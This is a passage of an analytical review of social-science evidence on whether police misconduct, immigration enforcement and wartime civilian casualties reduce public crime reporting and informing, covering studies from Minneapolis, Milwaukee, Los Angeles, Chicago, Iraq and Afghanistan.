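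The fall in "shots fired" calls also came late. For about four weeks after the murder, while protests were at their height, people made more of these calls than before, and then the number dropped quickly and stayed down. If anger at the police was keeping people from calling, the effect should have been strongest in those first weeks. Perhaps the unrest made people more alarmed by gunfire at first, or perhaps they later got used to it, since other research has found that residents of areas with the most gunfire report a smaller share of shots.

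Ang and colleagues tested whether gunfire had surged mainly in places where people seldom called anyway. They split neighbourhoods by how much residents had reported in 2019, and the ratio of calls to gunshots fell by more than half in both groups. They also checked whether the police had become slower to respond, which might discourage callers, and found little change in the three cities with data. Neither check corrects for the fact that extra gunfire lowers the ratio even if the number of calls stays the same.

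Their best evidence on motives comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people in about 160,000 households each year whether they were victims of a crime, whether they reported it and, if not, why. The researchers examined 8,287 incidents from 2020. The share that victims left unreported mainly because they mistrusted the police was 1.6 percentage points higher after May, a rise of about 13% relative to the year's average. The share they left unreported because they considered the matter private or minor did not measurably change.

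This survey avoids the problem with gunfire, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the ratio does. If other reasons for not reporting stayed the same, police lost between one and two reports for every hundred crimes. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, so it is borderline statistically significant. It also covers only victims, and witnesses with nothing at stake might be quicker to stop calling.

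The survey's category of "mistrust" is also broad. It includes victims who feared harassment or bias, and those who thought the police would arrive late, do a poor job or not consider the crime important. Someone who expects no result has an instrumental reason not to report a crime, and might still regard the police as entirely legitimate. The survey result therefore supports the claim that some people withdrew help, but it is weaker evidence that lost legitimacy was the cause.

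New York is a useful test because two teams studied it. Ang and colleagues found that its call-to-shot ratio fell by nearly half. *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd* (Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald, 2022) compared calls from the public just before and just after the murder. In New York, calls about violent crime, property crime and disorder all rose, and those about violence rose most in majority-Black areas. In Los Angeles, calls about disorder fell in majority-white areas. The changes were short-lived in both cities.

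The two results for New York are compatible if gunfire rose faster than calls. City Journal suggests they may also differ because New York's public records mix residents' calls with entries made by officers, so a drop in police activity can look like a drop in public cooperation. It examined five cities, including Minneapolis, where the records separate the two, and found no meaningful decline in calls from civilians. Ang and colleagues left out traffic stops and patrols, which removes some of the officers' entries but perhaps not all, since officers and residents can report the same kinds of incident.

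Some people probably became less willing to report crime after Floyd's murder, but far fewer than a halved ratio suggests. The victim survey and the "shots fired" calls are better evidence of how large the change was.

### Publicity and punishment

People can withdraw help over misconduct only if they hear of it. In an October 2023 draft, Ang and colleagues examined the five police killings from the year before Floyd's murder that were most searched for on Google. They found no sign that the call-to-shot ratio fell after any of them. At their peak, none of the five drew more than 1% of the searches that Floyd's murder did. But in Milwaukee and Minneapolis, the two cities with data from the time, the ratio fell sharply after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014.

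Mikdash and Zaiour, whose work Ang and colleagues discuss, studied dozens of lower-profile police killings in Minneapolis between 2009 and 2019. Detected gunfire rose by 3% to 6% on the blocks where the killings took place, but calls about gunfire did not change. If residents would normally call more as gunfire increased, this suggests at most a small loss of cooperation.

In Milwaukee, Desmond and colleagues found no change in calls from Black neighbourhoods in the weeks after officers beat Jude, when only he, the people around him and the officers knew about it. That fits the idea that publicity matters, but the comparison depends on disputed evidence that calls fell after the beating became public.

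Publicity complicates the case for restraint. A force that hides its misconduct may keep the public's help while the secret lasts, as Milwaukee's seems to have done for three months. A force can also lose help because of another force's misconduct. Chauvin worked in Minneapolis, yet the ratio fell in nearly all thirteen cities, and by a similar proportion in majority-white, majority-Black and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods. If even part of that fall reflects lost willingness to report, a police chief in Baltimore or Oakland could enforce every rule and still get fewer calls because of a video from another state. Each force would then share the benefits of its good conduct with other forces, which would weaken its own incentive to enforce its rules.

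Punishing the officers does not seem to bring the calls back quickly. A jury convicted Chauvin of murder on April 20, 2021, and more than 23 million Americans watched the verdict live on television. Ang and colleagues followed twelve of their cities until July 1 and found little evidence that the ratio of calls to gunshots recovered. They suggest that people may see the problem as too deep-rooted for one conviction to fix. However, the ratio is a poor measure here too, because if gunfire stayed high that spring, the ratio could have barely changed even if people had become more willing to call.

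The Milwaukee evidence on punishment suggests the same conclusion but is no stronger. In the original model, calls from Black neighbourhoods remained low weeks after the department had fired the officers. A fair test would need a case in which punishment came soon after the misconduct became public, and a measure of reporting that gunfire does not distort. Neither case has both, so the effect of accountability on reporting remains largely unknown.

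### Changes in police activity

A drop in calls is easier to interpret if researchers also know what the police were doing. Strom and Wire (2024), in *The Impact of Police Violence on Communities*, repeated the Milwaukee design in an unnamed, mid-sized city in the southeastern United States. In autumn 2016, police there stopped and frisked a Black man during a crackdown in a high-crime area, and an officer shot and killed him. People protested the next day, but the case got little attention outside the city.

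Strom and Wire, of the research institute RTI International, separated residents' 911 calls from activity that officers started, such as patrols and stops. They focused on the calls they considered discretionary, such as complaints about disturbances, property offences and noise, and compared the year before the shooting with the year after. In response to Zoorob's criticism, they also ran the analysis with periods of 42 and 62 weeks, and the results barely changed.

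Discretionary calls fell in majority-Black neighbourhoods, as they had in the original Milwaukee study. Calls about violent crime did not change significantly in the city as a whole, although there were too few to analyse by neighbourhood. The pattern was similar in Los Angeles after Floyd's murder, where only calls about disorder fell significantly. People may call about a robbery whatever they think of the police, because nobody else will come, but more readily stop calling about a noisy party or a broken window. If so, the police mostly lose low-stakes help after a scandal. That loss can still matter, since a complaint about a noisy house may be the first sign of a drug business.

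Officers also shifted their attention to other parts of the city. Strom and Wire report that officer-initiated activity fell immediately and sharply in majority-Black neighbourhoods and rose slightly in white ones. Residents who saw fewer patrols may have concluded that calling about a disturbance was pointless, so the drop in their calls could reflect lower expectations as well as lost trust. These explanations are hard to separate in this study because both changes followed the same event.

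The department concluded soon afterwards that the shooting had not violated policy or procedure, but residents of majority-Black neighbourhoods still made fewer emergency calls. The officer's compliance with the department's rules was not enough to prevent this decline, whatever mix of distrust and low expectations caused it.

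## Immigration enforcement: lawful action that deters reporting

Police can also lose the public's help because of a policy that is lawful and aimed at criminals. In 2009 William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, complained in a newspaper column that immigrants in the city were afraid of any contact with his officers. "A person reporting a crime should never fear being deported," he wrote. *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, by the economists Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst, quotes the column. The paper studies a federal programme called Secure Communities, which other police chiefs expected to worsen this fear.

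### How Secure Communities worked

When American police book someone into a local jail, they take fingerprints and send them to the FBI for a criminal background check. Under Secure Communities, which began in 2008, the prints also went to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with records of immigration violations, border crossings and expired visas. If the person seemed deportable, the department's enforcement agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), could ask the jail to hold him until its agents took custody. Local officials could refuse to hold the person, but they could not stop the fingerprints from reaching the federal government.

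The programme led to more than 400,000 deportations between 2008 and 2014, according to EconoFact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025). The government suspended it from November 2014 to January 2017. The automatic check still runs, though no longer under that name, as James explains in *When Law Enforcement Meets ICE*.

The federal government had legal authority for all this. Even the Center for Policing Equity (2025), which campaigns against such cooperation, traces immigration enforcement to Congress's constitutional powers and the executive's authority to carry out immigration law. ICE did sometimes break the law. By one estimate, it unlawfully detained about 3,600 US citizens through the programme between 2008 and 2011. But even officers who followed every rule sent the fingerprints of each person they arrested to the immigration authorities.

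The check applied to people under arrest, so it posed little direct risk to witnesses or victims, but many residents believed otherwise. In a 2012 survey, 44% of Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police after a crime because officers might ask about their immigration status or that of people they knew. The figure was 70% among unauthorised immigrants and 28% among Latinos born in the United States, who could not be deported themselves but might have a parent or neighbour who could.

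### Less reporting, more crime

Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst tested whether people acted on these fears. They used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which measures crime separately from reporting. Counties joined Secure Communities at different times between October 2008 and January 2013, mainly because of technical and staffing limits, and local crime rates did not predict which joined early. The researchers could therefore compare Hispanic residents in counties that had joined with those in the last quarter of counties, which joined after August 2011. They measured the change in reporting in the early counties minus the change in the late ones over the same months.

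The July 2024 draft gives the fullest account of the results. Transfers from local jails to ICE rose by 54%. Hispanic victims reported 33% of crimes to the police before the programme, and this share fell by about 9 percentage points, or 30%, afterwards. Hispanic residents' chance of suffering a crime in a given month also rose by 0.15 percentage points from a base of 0.9%, an increase of 16%. The same increase nationwide would mean 1.3 million additional crimes in two years. Reporting and victimisation did not measurably change among non-Hispanic people overall, but those in heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods also suffered more crime.

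The researchers explain the rise in crime with a simple model. In slightly rearranged form, the penalty an offender can expect is:

expected penalty = r × a × (x + p × D)

Here *r* is the share of crimes that victims report, *a* is the chance that police catch the offender once they know of the crime, and *x* is the ordinary punishment. *D* is the harm from deportation, and *p* is the chance that an arrest leads to a referral to immigration officials. Secure Communities raised *p*, which makes crime riskier for anyone who could be deported. But victims also fear deportation, so *r* falls, which reduces the risk for all offenders. Offenders who are citizens can't be deported, so only the fall in *r* affects them, and crime becomes less risky for them overall.

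Arrest records from 75 cities fit this account. After the programme began, the Hispanic share of people arrested in Hispanic neighbourhoods fell by 1.5 percentage points from 54%. If lost jobs and wages had pushed Hispanic residents into crime, that share should have risen. This inference assumes that police did not change whom they arrested, which cannot be confirmed from the records. Among groups of counties that joined the programme in the same month, those with larger falls in reporting also tended to have larger rises in crime.

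The evidence is weaker on whether offenders faced less risk. Police made an arrest in only 4.4% of crimes against Hispanic victims to begin with, and the estimated drop of 1.6 percentage points, though proportionally large, could be due to chance. A burglar might not notice that drop, but he might notice that his victims don't call the police. In interviews for other research, offenders said they chose Hispanic victims partly for that reason.

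### What police records miss

*Community Engagement and Public Safety* estimates, in the abstract of its 2026 version, that a 10% fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9%. If a town has 100 offences and victims report half of them, the police record 50. If reporting then falls by a tenth, to 45%, offences would rise to 107.9 and the police would record 48.6. Recorded crime would fall by almost 3% even though actual crime had risen by almost 8%.

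This helps explain why earlier studies based on police records found that Secure Communities made no real difference to crime. However, the unchanged number of reported crimes does not quite fit the other central estimates of Gonçalves and colleagues. With a 30% fall in reporting and a 16% rise in offending, 33 reported crimes should become about 27. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because they estimated each effect separately and each has a margin of error, but it is a reason to treat the exact sizes with caution. The 7.9% is also higher than the 5% to 6% that the same calculation gave in the 2024 draft.

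Fear could have biased the survey results, since someone who avoids the police may also avoid a government interviewer. But response rates barely changed, even in heavily Hispanic areas. The researchers calculated that, in the worst case, refusals would account for about a quarter of the measured rise in victimisation.

Reporting fell mostly for property crime, which Hispanic victims became 34% less likely to report. Their reporting of violent crime did not fall significantly. As in the southeastern city that Strom and Wire studied, the police seem to have lost mainly the less urgent kind of help. Estimates of the change in violence vary widely. Gonçalves and colleagues found a 15% rise that could be due to chance. Baumer and Xie (2023), in *Federal-Local Partnerships on Immigration Law Enforcement*, used the same survey with a different statistical method and found a significant rise in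 violence against Latinos, which the 2024 draft puts at 86%.

### The case for enforcement

Supporters of these programmes argue that deporting offenders prevents crime and that enforcement reduces crime reporting little or not at all. In support of the second claim, the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, cites a 2009 study of Collier County, Florida, in *Immigration Enforcement and Community Policing*. The study found that after sheriff's deputies gained the power to enforce immigration law under the federal 287(g) scheme, deportations of offenders rose but patterns of crime reporting did not change. The paper also cites research suggesting that immigrants who do not report crimes usually have reasons other than enforcement, and that their economic position affects their trust in the police more than enforcement does.

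The Florida study counted calls for service, which could have stayed level even if reporting fell. Under Secure Communities, reported crime stayed level while reporting fell. The Florida result therefore neither rules out a loss of reporting nor provides evidence of one. The study also covered only one county, which may have been different from others.

The work of Gonçalves and colleagues gives some support to the argument that immigration enforcement deters crime. Offending rose less than they would have expected from earlier research on how crime responds to reporting, and fear of deportation may explain part of the difference by deterring some offenders. Crime against Hispanic residents also rose less in counties where more of the deportations followed felonies, which suggests that narrower enforcement might do less harm or even reduce crime. For the population as a whole, however, the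 researchers could rule out a fall in victimisation of more than 3.3%.

### Calls during the raids of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the federal government began sending large numbers of immigration agents into American cities. The evidence on crime reporting during these operations comes mostly from newspapers' counts of calls to police, which are much harder to interpret than a victim survey.

Large-scale immigration raids began in Los Angeles on June 6, 2025. Over the next two weeks, the city's police recorded about 44,000 calls for service, 28% fewer than the nearly 61,000 recorded on the same days in 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *After ICE raids surged this summer, calls to LAPD plummeted*, 2025). But the police usually log a call when they send a car, and officers left many less urgent calls unanswered because the department was on tactical alert during street protests over the raids. Once normal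 operations resumed, calls were only about 5% below the previous year.

Falling crime could account for much of that 5%. The city had 22,000 fewer crimes in 2025 than the year before, and the American Communities Project notes that the decline began before the summer. People were also going out less, so fewer were on the street to be robbed or to prompt complaints. Businesses near nine enforcement sites in Los Angeles County had 46,000 fewer visits within two weeks, according to the UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute's *UCLA Report Finds Immigration Enforcement Surge Triggered Immediate and Lasting Economic Disruption* (2026).

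Calls fell less in the nine police districts with Latino majorities than elsewhere, which weakens the case that fear of deportation caused the decline. Domestic violence calls support that explanation better. They fell by 7% after the raids began and kept falling when calls about other family disputes had started to recover, and the dip persisted in the Latino-majority districts. Emptier streets are unlikely to explain this drop, because they do not protect people from a violent partner, and more time at home may put them in greater danger.

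Earlier studies of Los Angeles had mixed results. Muchow and Amuedo-Dorantes (2020) found that between 2014 and 2017, domestic violence calls fell in areas with many Latino noncitizens when Google searches about immigration enforcement rose. *Immigration Raids and 911 Calls in Hispanic Communities* (Huang 2019), a student paper, examined six large raids in 2017 and 2018. Calls from Hispanic areas of the city dropped during the raids, but ordinary variation by weekday and season seemed to explain the drop.

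As immigration enforcement increased in Los Angeles, foreign-born patients made fewer emergency room visits, but doctors admitted a larger share of those who came (Millman, 2026, *As Immigration Enforcement Increased in L.A., Foreign-Born Patients Made Fewer ER Visits*). This could mean that people put off care until they were very ill. If they treated crime the same way, they would have kept reporting the worst incidents to the police and left the others unreported.

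Chicago's figures have similar problems. After a federal operation began, emergency calls between September 1 and October 27, 2025 were 14% lower than a year earlier. The Chicago Tribune found in *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols* (2025) that calls fell by more than 21% in Little Village, a largely Mexican American neighbourhood. But violent crime was falling even faster in the police district that includes Little Village. By late October, homicides were down 45% from a year earlier and robberies were down by more than half.

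The timing somewhat supports fear as a cause. Calls in Chicago were down only 6% over the whole year to late October, so they fell much more steeply during the operation than before it. Fewer people outdoors would not obviously explain that change, because phone location data described in NPR's *New report shows the economic toll of ICE raids* (2026) suggest that travel between immigrant and other neighbourhoods had already collapsed in January. It may have dropped further in the autumn, however.

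The main evidence for Minneapolis and St. Paul is a survey by the University of California, San Diego, after an operation in early 2026 that involved 3,000 to 4,000 federal agents. According to the Latin Times, nearly 60% of residents said they were less likely to trust local police, and about 40% said they would be less likely to seek help from the authorities. These are stated intentions, not records of calls for help, but they suggest that the reaction spread well beyond immigrants.

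Some victims probably stayed silent, especially about violence at home, but the headline falls of 14% and 28% are poor estimates of how many. Researchers have not yet analysed a victim survey covering these months, which could settle more than any count of calls.

### Fear of what a call may lead to

According to step 2 of the cooperation argument, people grant an authority more legitimacy when they see it keep to rules. Under Secure Communities, people feared what the authorities would do while following the rules. A burglary victim could think the local police were decent and accept that the federal government was entitled to deport her brother, yet still not call the police. None of these studies measured legitimacy, so they cannot show whether people lost respect for the police or feared the consequences of calling. Matt DeMateo, who runs a charity in Little Village, told the Tribune,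 "It's less about trust in police, it's more about fear."

Local police have tried to reassure immigrants. Chicago's superintendent, Larry Snelling, said his officers would not ask victims about their immigration status or turn them over to anyone, but he could not promise the same for ICE. In January 2025 ICE withdrew a policy that told its agents to generally avoid detaining victims of violent crime. Congress created a visa for victims of some serious crimes who help investigators, but the government issues only 10,000 a year, and by 2023 the backlog exceeded 325,000.

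Residents also judge the police by whom they work with. A community leader in Chicago's Little Village said that videos appearing to show officers working alongside federal agents had deepened distrust there. In much of the country, police cooperate with federal agents openly. Villagran (2026) describes in *Inside the ‘Shadow Surge’ Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* how ICE has relied on local police agencies to raise its arrests. Fearful residents in those places have more reason to treat a call to the police as a call to ICE.

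If fear of deportation keeps victims from reporting crimes, reducing that fear should increase reporting. Gonçalves and colleagues cite two studies in which reporting by Hispanic victims rose, by 9% in one and 4% in the other, after reforms that made policy friendlier to immigrants. Both increases are much smaller than the 30% fall under Secure Communities, though the reforms were different enough that the sizes are hard to compare. The results suggest that legal limits encourage cooperation when they protect the person deciding whether to call the police, for example by keeping a victim's name from immigration agents. The fingerprint check was also lawful, but it did not protect victims in this way.

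## Civilian harm and the flow of tips in Iraq and Afghanistan

A crime victim in Los Angeles or Chicago seldom risks death by calling the police. During the Iraq war, insurgents stopped people at improvised checkpoints and checked the outgoing calls on their phones. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) write that insurgents would almost certainly torture and kill any informant they discovered.

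The American-led Coalition badly needed informers because its troops could hit almost any target they could locate but struggled to tell insurgents out of uniform from civilians. Condra and Shapiro (2010), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, quote a soldier who said, "The hardest part is picking out the bad guys." Coalition troops also sometimes killed civilians by accident, so researchers can test whether people give less help to an army that has just harmed their neighbours.

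### Legitimacy in the army's manual

In December 2006, with the war in Iraq going badly, the Army and Marine Corps issued the manual *Counterinsurgency*. It became the framework for the following year's "surge" of extra troops (Karlborg 2015, *The Ambiguous Host-Citizen Contract*).

The U.S. Army manual starts from the idea that every government rules by a mixture of consent and coercion. A legitimate government relies mainly on consent, so it needs less force to govern. People stop obeying an illegitimate one as soon as its power to punish them fails. The manual lists six possible signs of legitimacy:

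- security for the population
- leaders chosen in a way that most people consider fair
- wide participation in politics, or support for it
- a level of corruption that the culture accepts
- an acceptable level and pace of development
- acceptance by major social institutions

After a serious breakdown of order, security may be enough by itself.

Law is central to this account. According to the manual, a government that respects existing, impersonal rules can win lasting support. Torture, unlawful detention and excessive force are self-defeating, even against insurgents who ignore the law, and news of abuses travels fast. People help a government more actively as it becomes more legitimate. These claims are close to the first three steps of the cooperation argument.

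The manual's paragraph on informants is more pragmatic. It states that nothing demoralises insurgents more than learning that their own members or trusted supporters are deserting or talking to the authorities. Soldiers can attract such people with rewards or the fear of prosecution, but informants must also be confident that the government can protect them and their families. Elsewhere the manual says that people do not actively support a government, even one they prefer, until they believe it has the strength and will to win. A government could satisfy these practical motives without anyone believing in its right to rule.

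The next edition, the U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014), still treats legitimacy as a central issue but defines it as whatever authority the local population accepts. It says that coercion that fits local norms need not damage legitimacy, and that even a government or insurgency that people consider illegitimate can control them effectively by force.

Karlborg compared the two editions. In the first, American forces could win legitimacy for the local government by taking it from the insurgents. In the second, they could not secure it unless that government was willing and able to earn it. The first edition had also assumed that the United States and the government it was helping would want the same things. *What the Army's New COIN Manual Is Missing* (Ladwig 2014) calls that assumption a critical error.

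Sitaraman (2014) notes in *The Rule of Law and the New Counterinsurgency Field Manual* that the army moved its legal guidance from an appendix to its own chapter, with much of the content unchanged. The army thus kept its legal limits but promised less benefit from observing them.

### A game with three players

In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) built a three-player formal model of the link between civilians and intelligence. Insurgents choose how much violence to use against the government, which also harms civilians. At the same time, the government chooses how much military force to use, which harms civilians too, and how much to spend on services such as local aid projects. Civilians then decide whether to tell the government what they know about the insurgents.

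In a much simplified version, a civilian informs when:

v + g > m + r + n

*v* is the harm insurgents do to civilians, and *g* is the value of the services people will receive if the government gains control. On the other side, *m* is the harm government soldiers do, *r* is the retaliation an informer can expect, and *n* is the community's disapproval of informing.

Insurgents can work this out too. They want to be as violent as possible without driving people to inform, so they stop where *v* equals *m* + *r* + *n* − *g*. Berman and his colleagues call this limit the non-cooperation constraint. If *m* is 1, *r* is 5, *n* is 2 and *g* is 3, insurgents can do 5 units of harm before people start to inform. If soldiers become careless and *m* rises to 3, insurgents can do 7 units.

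The model also predicts that better services reduce violence, because they give people more reason to want the government in control. In a 2008 version, Berman and colleagues found this pattern in Iraq, particularly for small projects and after the surge began.

The inequality has no term for whether soldiers obey the law or whether people think the government has a right to rule. In the model, a lawful air strike has the same effect as an unlawful one that does the same harm. Legal limits help only if they change a quantity in the inequality, for example by making soldiers more careful or helping to protect informers. The model is therefore closer to the instrumental explanation of cooperation than to Tyler's.

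### Tips in Iraq

The first large test of this idea measured attacks instead of tips, because the military kept its records of tips secret. Condra and Shapiro examined weekly figures for Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to early 2009. Insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. The changes lasted less than four weeks and were largest in mixed and highly urban districts. This pattern fits the idea that harm to civilians changed how much people told the Coalition. But attacks could also rise because angry relatives join the insurgents, so a count of tips would be better evidence.

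Shaver and Shapiro later obtained data on the tips themselves. In January 2005 the Coalition had opened a national hotline, which Iraqis reached by dialling 130. The Coalition modelled it on a British Army line in Northern Ireland and advertised it on billboards, television and cigarette lighters. People also sent tips through dozens of regional hotlines, by email and to commanders' mobile phones. Because insurgents flooded the lines with hostile calls, the researchers used only tips that Iraqi and Coalition staff had judged useful.

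The figures came from declassified charts, which the researchers converted back into numbers with software. The charts covered 60 weeks from June 2007 to July 2008 in 13 provinces that accounted for about 99% of recorded combat. For civilian deaths, Shaver and Shapiro used Iraq Body Count, a non-profit project that compiles press reports. They focused on accidental deaths during combat and handled sectarian killings separately. In an average week, insurgents caused 3.3 accidental deaths per province and the Coalition caused 1.7.

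The basic comparison was between changes from one week to the next:

change in tips = b₁ × (last week's change in Coalition-caused deaths) + b₂ × (last week's change in insurgent-caused deaths) + controls

Suppose Coalition troops accidentally kill two civilians in a province in week 5, after killing none in week 4. The researchers ask whether people there then send fewer tips in week 6 than in week 5. Comparing week-to-week changes removes the effect of lasting differences between provinces, such as Baghdad's much larger population.

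*b₁* and *b₂* can be read as effects only if sudden rises in accidental deaths are unrelated to anything else that would change the number of tips a week later. Shaver and Shapiro defend this assumption on the grounds that whether a stray bullet or a roadside bomb kills a passer-by depends partly on who happens to be walking past. The assumption would fail if, for example, troops moved into a new town, where they both fought more and met more people willing to talk.

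To test for such problems, the researchers controlled for earlier fighting, deaths and tips, which mostly made the estimates larger. They also checked whether tips in one week were related to accidental deaths the following week, which should not happen if chance explains the deaths. Only one of twelve estimates showed such a link. A remaining weakness is that provinces are large, with a median population of about a million, so some of the random variation between towns averages out.

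The draft and the published article, Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, give noticeably different results.

| Change in useful tips the next week | 2016 draft | 2021, unweighted | 2021, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each civilian killed by insurgents | about 0.5 more | about 0.2 more | about 0.24 more |
| For each civilian killed by the Coalition | about 0.8 fewer | not statistically significant | about 0.64 fewer |

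The effects run in the same direction in both versions, but the published estimate for insurgents is at most half the earlier one. The estimate for the Coalition now depends on how provinces are weighted; the draft gave more weight to those with more people. This is a problem for the cooperation argument, because an army can control the harm it does itself, but the study's evidence is stronger for harm done by the other side.

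In the draft, the drop in tips after a Coalition killing was about 60% larger than the rise after an insurgent one. Shaver and Shapiro had expected this because Iraqis who were angry with the Coalition could simply keep quiet, as most did anyway, while those angry with insurgents had to risk death to inform on them. Gangs in Baltimore are also protected by the fact that silence is safer than informing. However, the evidence that the two effects differed in size was weak (*p* = 0.16). If they were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in six.

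The effects are also small. In an average province and week, the Coalition accidentally killed 1.7 civilians. On the weighted 2021 estimate, avoiding all of these killings would have yielded roughly one more useful tip (1.7 × 0.64 ≈ 1.1). The median was 24 useful tips per province and week. One tip can matter a great deal, as when a tip led troops to a bomb factory in western Iraq with canisters of chlorine and barrels of nitric acid, but many others must have led to much less.

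This calculation may understate how much a force loses by killing civilians. It covers only the following week, so it misses any slower loss of trust. It also leaves out tips to the insurgents, because nobody has data on them. A family that lost a child to a Coalition shell might have stopped calling the hotline and also started giving tips to the insurgents.

The study measures the effect of harm, not the effect of breaking rules. The law of war does not forbid every accidental civilian death, and Condra and Shapiro note that it leaves commanders substantial latitude. An army could therefore lose tips while staying within the law, much as local police lost crime reports under Secure Communities. To avoid this, it would need rules stricter than the law requires. The United States tightened its limits on the use of force in Afghanistan in 2009, and officials cited civilian cooperation as one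 reason.

### Tips in Afghanistan

*Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) extended the Iraq work to cover what soldiers gained from the tips. It used declassified military records of the Afghan war, which include 97,006 reports of intelligence from civilians. Civilians gave much of this intelligence to soldiers in person, and used hotlines less than in Iraq.

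For each of 398 districts, Wright and colleagues compared the weekly number of tips with the number of insurgent attacks that killed or injured civilians the week before. They controlled for lasting differences between districts, nationwide events and the amount of fighting over the previous four weeks. As in Iraq, they treated the remaining variation in these attacks as chance.

Each additional attack that harmed civilians led to about 0.18 more tips the following week, or roughly one more tip for every five or six attacks. An average district, with about 63,700 people, produced one tip every two weeks, so 0.18 more tips in a week is an increase of about a third. Such attacks were rare, however. A rise of one standard deviation in these attacks increased tips by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 12% of the weekly average. The article's introduction describes the same rise as fourfold, which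 does not match its table.

People seem to have responded only when they could tell who was to blame. Wright and colleagues found no clear increase in tips when mortars or rockets, which witnesses often cannot trace to whoever fired them, caused the harm. Tips did increase after harm from roadside bombs, which Afghans could more easily link to insurgents. This fits the first step of the cooperation argument, that people must notice how an armed group behaves before they can respond to it.

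Successful operations increased after tips increased. The table converts the study's estimates into results per 100 tips, counting only the week after the tips came in.

| Result for government forces | Type of tip | Additional results per 100 tips |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside bombs found and cleared | About bombs | 4.1 |
| Weapons caches found | About bombs | 2.3 |
| Insurgents captured | All | 1.3 |
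| Raids on safe houses | All | 0.3 |

Wright and colleagues report the first result as one additional bomb cleared for every 12 bomb-related tips, but the estimate in their table implies one for every 24. Either way, it takes many tips to clear one more bomb, though each one cleared protects soldiers who would have driven over it.

The evidence that tips produce results is also weaker than the evidence that civilian harm affects tips. A unit that patrols more will probably hear more from residents and find more bombs, even if the residents' information is useless. The researchers controlled for the level of fighting, which partly addresses this problem, and tips about bombs predicted bomb clearances better than tips in general did.

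If an attack that harms civilians brings 0.18 tips and each tip brings 0.013 captures, as the two sets of estimates suggest, insurgents lose one additional fighter to capture for about every 420 such attacks. The true effect is probably larger, because the records include only attacks that government forces observed, so some weeks that appear free of civilian harm were not. Still, insurgents would hardly notice a penalty of this size.

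The records contain no usable data on harm caused by government or foreign forces. NATO's International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan collected such data, but the researchers tried for several years to obtain detailed records and failed. The study therefore supports the idea that people become more willing to inform on insurgents who carelessly harm civilians, but it cannot test whether soldiers get more help from people by taking care to avoid such harm.

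In a survey of 86,524 Afghans in 2013 and 2014, about 45% said they were very likely to report a roadside bomb. Other things being equal, this share was about 9 percentage points lower among people who thought the government did too little to avoid killing civilians, and about 11 points higher among those who thought the same of insurgents. The two differences are similar in size, so the survey provides no evidence that people punished the government more heavily than the insurgents. However, the answers are only stated intentions, and someone who already dislikes the government may both judge it careless and refuse to help it.

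### Who did the harm

In other research in Afghanistan, people's response depended much more on who had caused the harm. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) asked Afghans about harm they had suffered and which side they supported. As Shaver and Shapiro summarise the results, people who said ISAF had harmed them supported it less and the Taliban more. People who said the Taliban had harmed them supported the Taliban less and ISAF more, but this effect was much weaker and could have been due to chance.

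American officials had the same impression. The Defense Department complained in 2010 that insurgents caused 80% of civilian casualties but that Afghans blamed foreign forces for all of them.

These findings need not contradict the rise in tips. Lyall and his colleagues measured support across the population, while a tip takes only one person. In a district of 63,700 people that produces one tip every two weeks, almost nobody informs. If a Taliban bomb kills a boy and his uncle tells a patrol who planted it, the number of tips rises even though the rest of the village feels as it did before. For an army that wants information, average opinion may therefore matter less than whether a few angry people can reach it safely. Mobile phones probably helped them do so. Shapiro and Weidmann found that insurgent violence fell as phone coverage spread in Iraq, and the Taliban ordered Afghan phone companies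 to shut down their towers at night to stop people calling in tips.

Ethnicity affects these judgements too. In experiments by Lyall, Imai and Shiraito, Afghans read or heard short descriptions of harm to civilians, and changing the ethnicity mentioned could change how much they approved of informing. A villager might forgive a militia from his own group for harm he would hold against outsiders. Because soldiers cannot change their ethnicity, a foreign army may get less help than a local one that follows the same rules or worse ones.

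The Coalition's handling of its Iraqi hotline suggests it understood this. It presented the line as a service run by Iraqis and handed it over to Iraq's interior ministry in November 2007. It also kept the line separate from its programme of cash rewards, because it feared these would put off people who wanted to call as good Samaritans.

Insurgents can also follow rules, which weakens the fifth step of the cooperation argument. An armed group does not need to accept any legal limits to see the advantage in sparing people who could betray it. Victor Corpus, a communist rebel in the Philippines who later became a general on the government side, recalled that guerrilla discipline was very strict because rebels who lost popular support would soon walk into ambushes. He thought the same applied to soldiers. If you harm one innocent person, he said, "that whole area will become your enemy." The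 Taliban's code of conduct forbade indiscriminate violence against civilians, though the group also tried to blame foreign troops for the harm it did.

### The case for coercion

Hazelton, in *The “Hearts and Minds” Fallacy*, disputes the idea that governments defeat insurgencies by winning over the population. In Hazelton's account, a government has to do three things:

- make fairly cheap deals with rival members of the elite, such as warlords and traditional rulers, who bring fighters and information
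- use brute force to control civilians, so that fewer resources reach the insurgents
- use force against the insurgents until they can no longer fight or no longer want to

Hazelton acknowledges that this does great moral and human harm. Information still matters in this account, but a warlord supplies it because he has been offered something, whatever he thinks of the government's methods. If Hazelton is right, voluntary help from the public is worth much less than the cooperation argument assumes, and a government can get much of the same information through pay and fear.

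Condra and Shapiro found no consensus on why violence in Iraq's Anbar province began to fall in mid-2006. Some analysts believe that residents turned on the insurgents because foreign militants had killed too many civilians, as the three-player model would predict. Others think local militias that had been fighting the Coalition simply changed sides. If so, the Coalition made the kind of deal that Hazelton describes.

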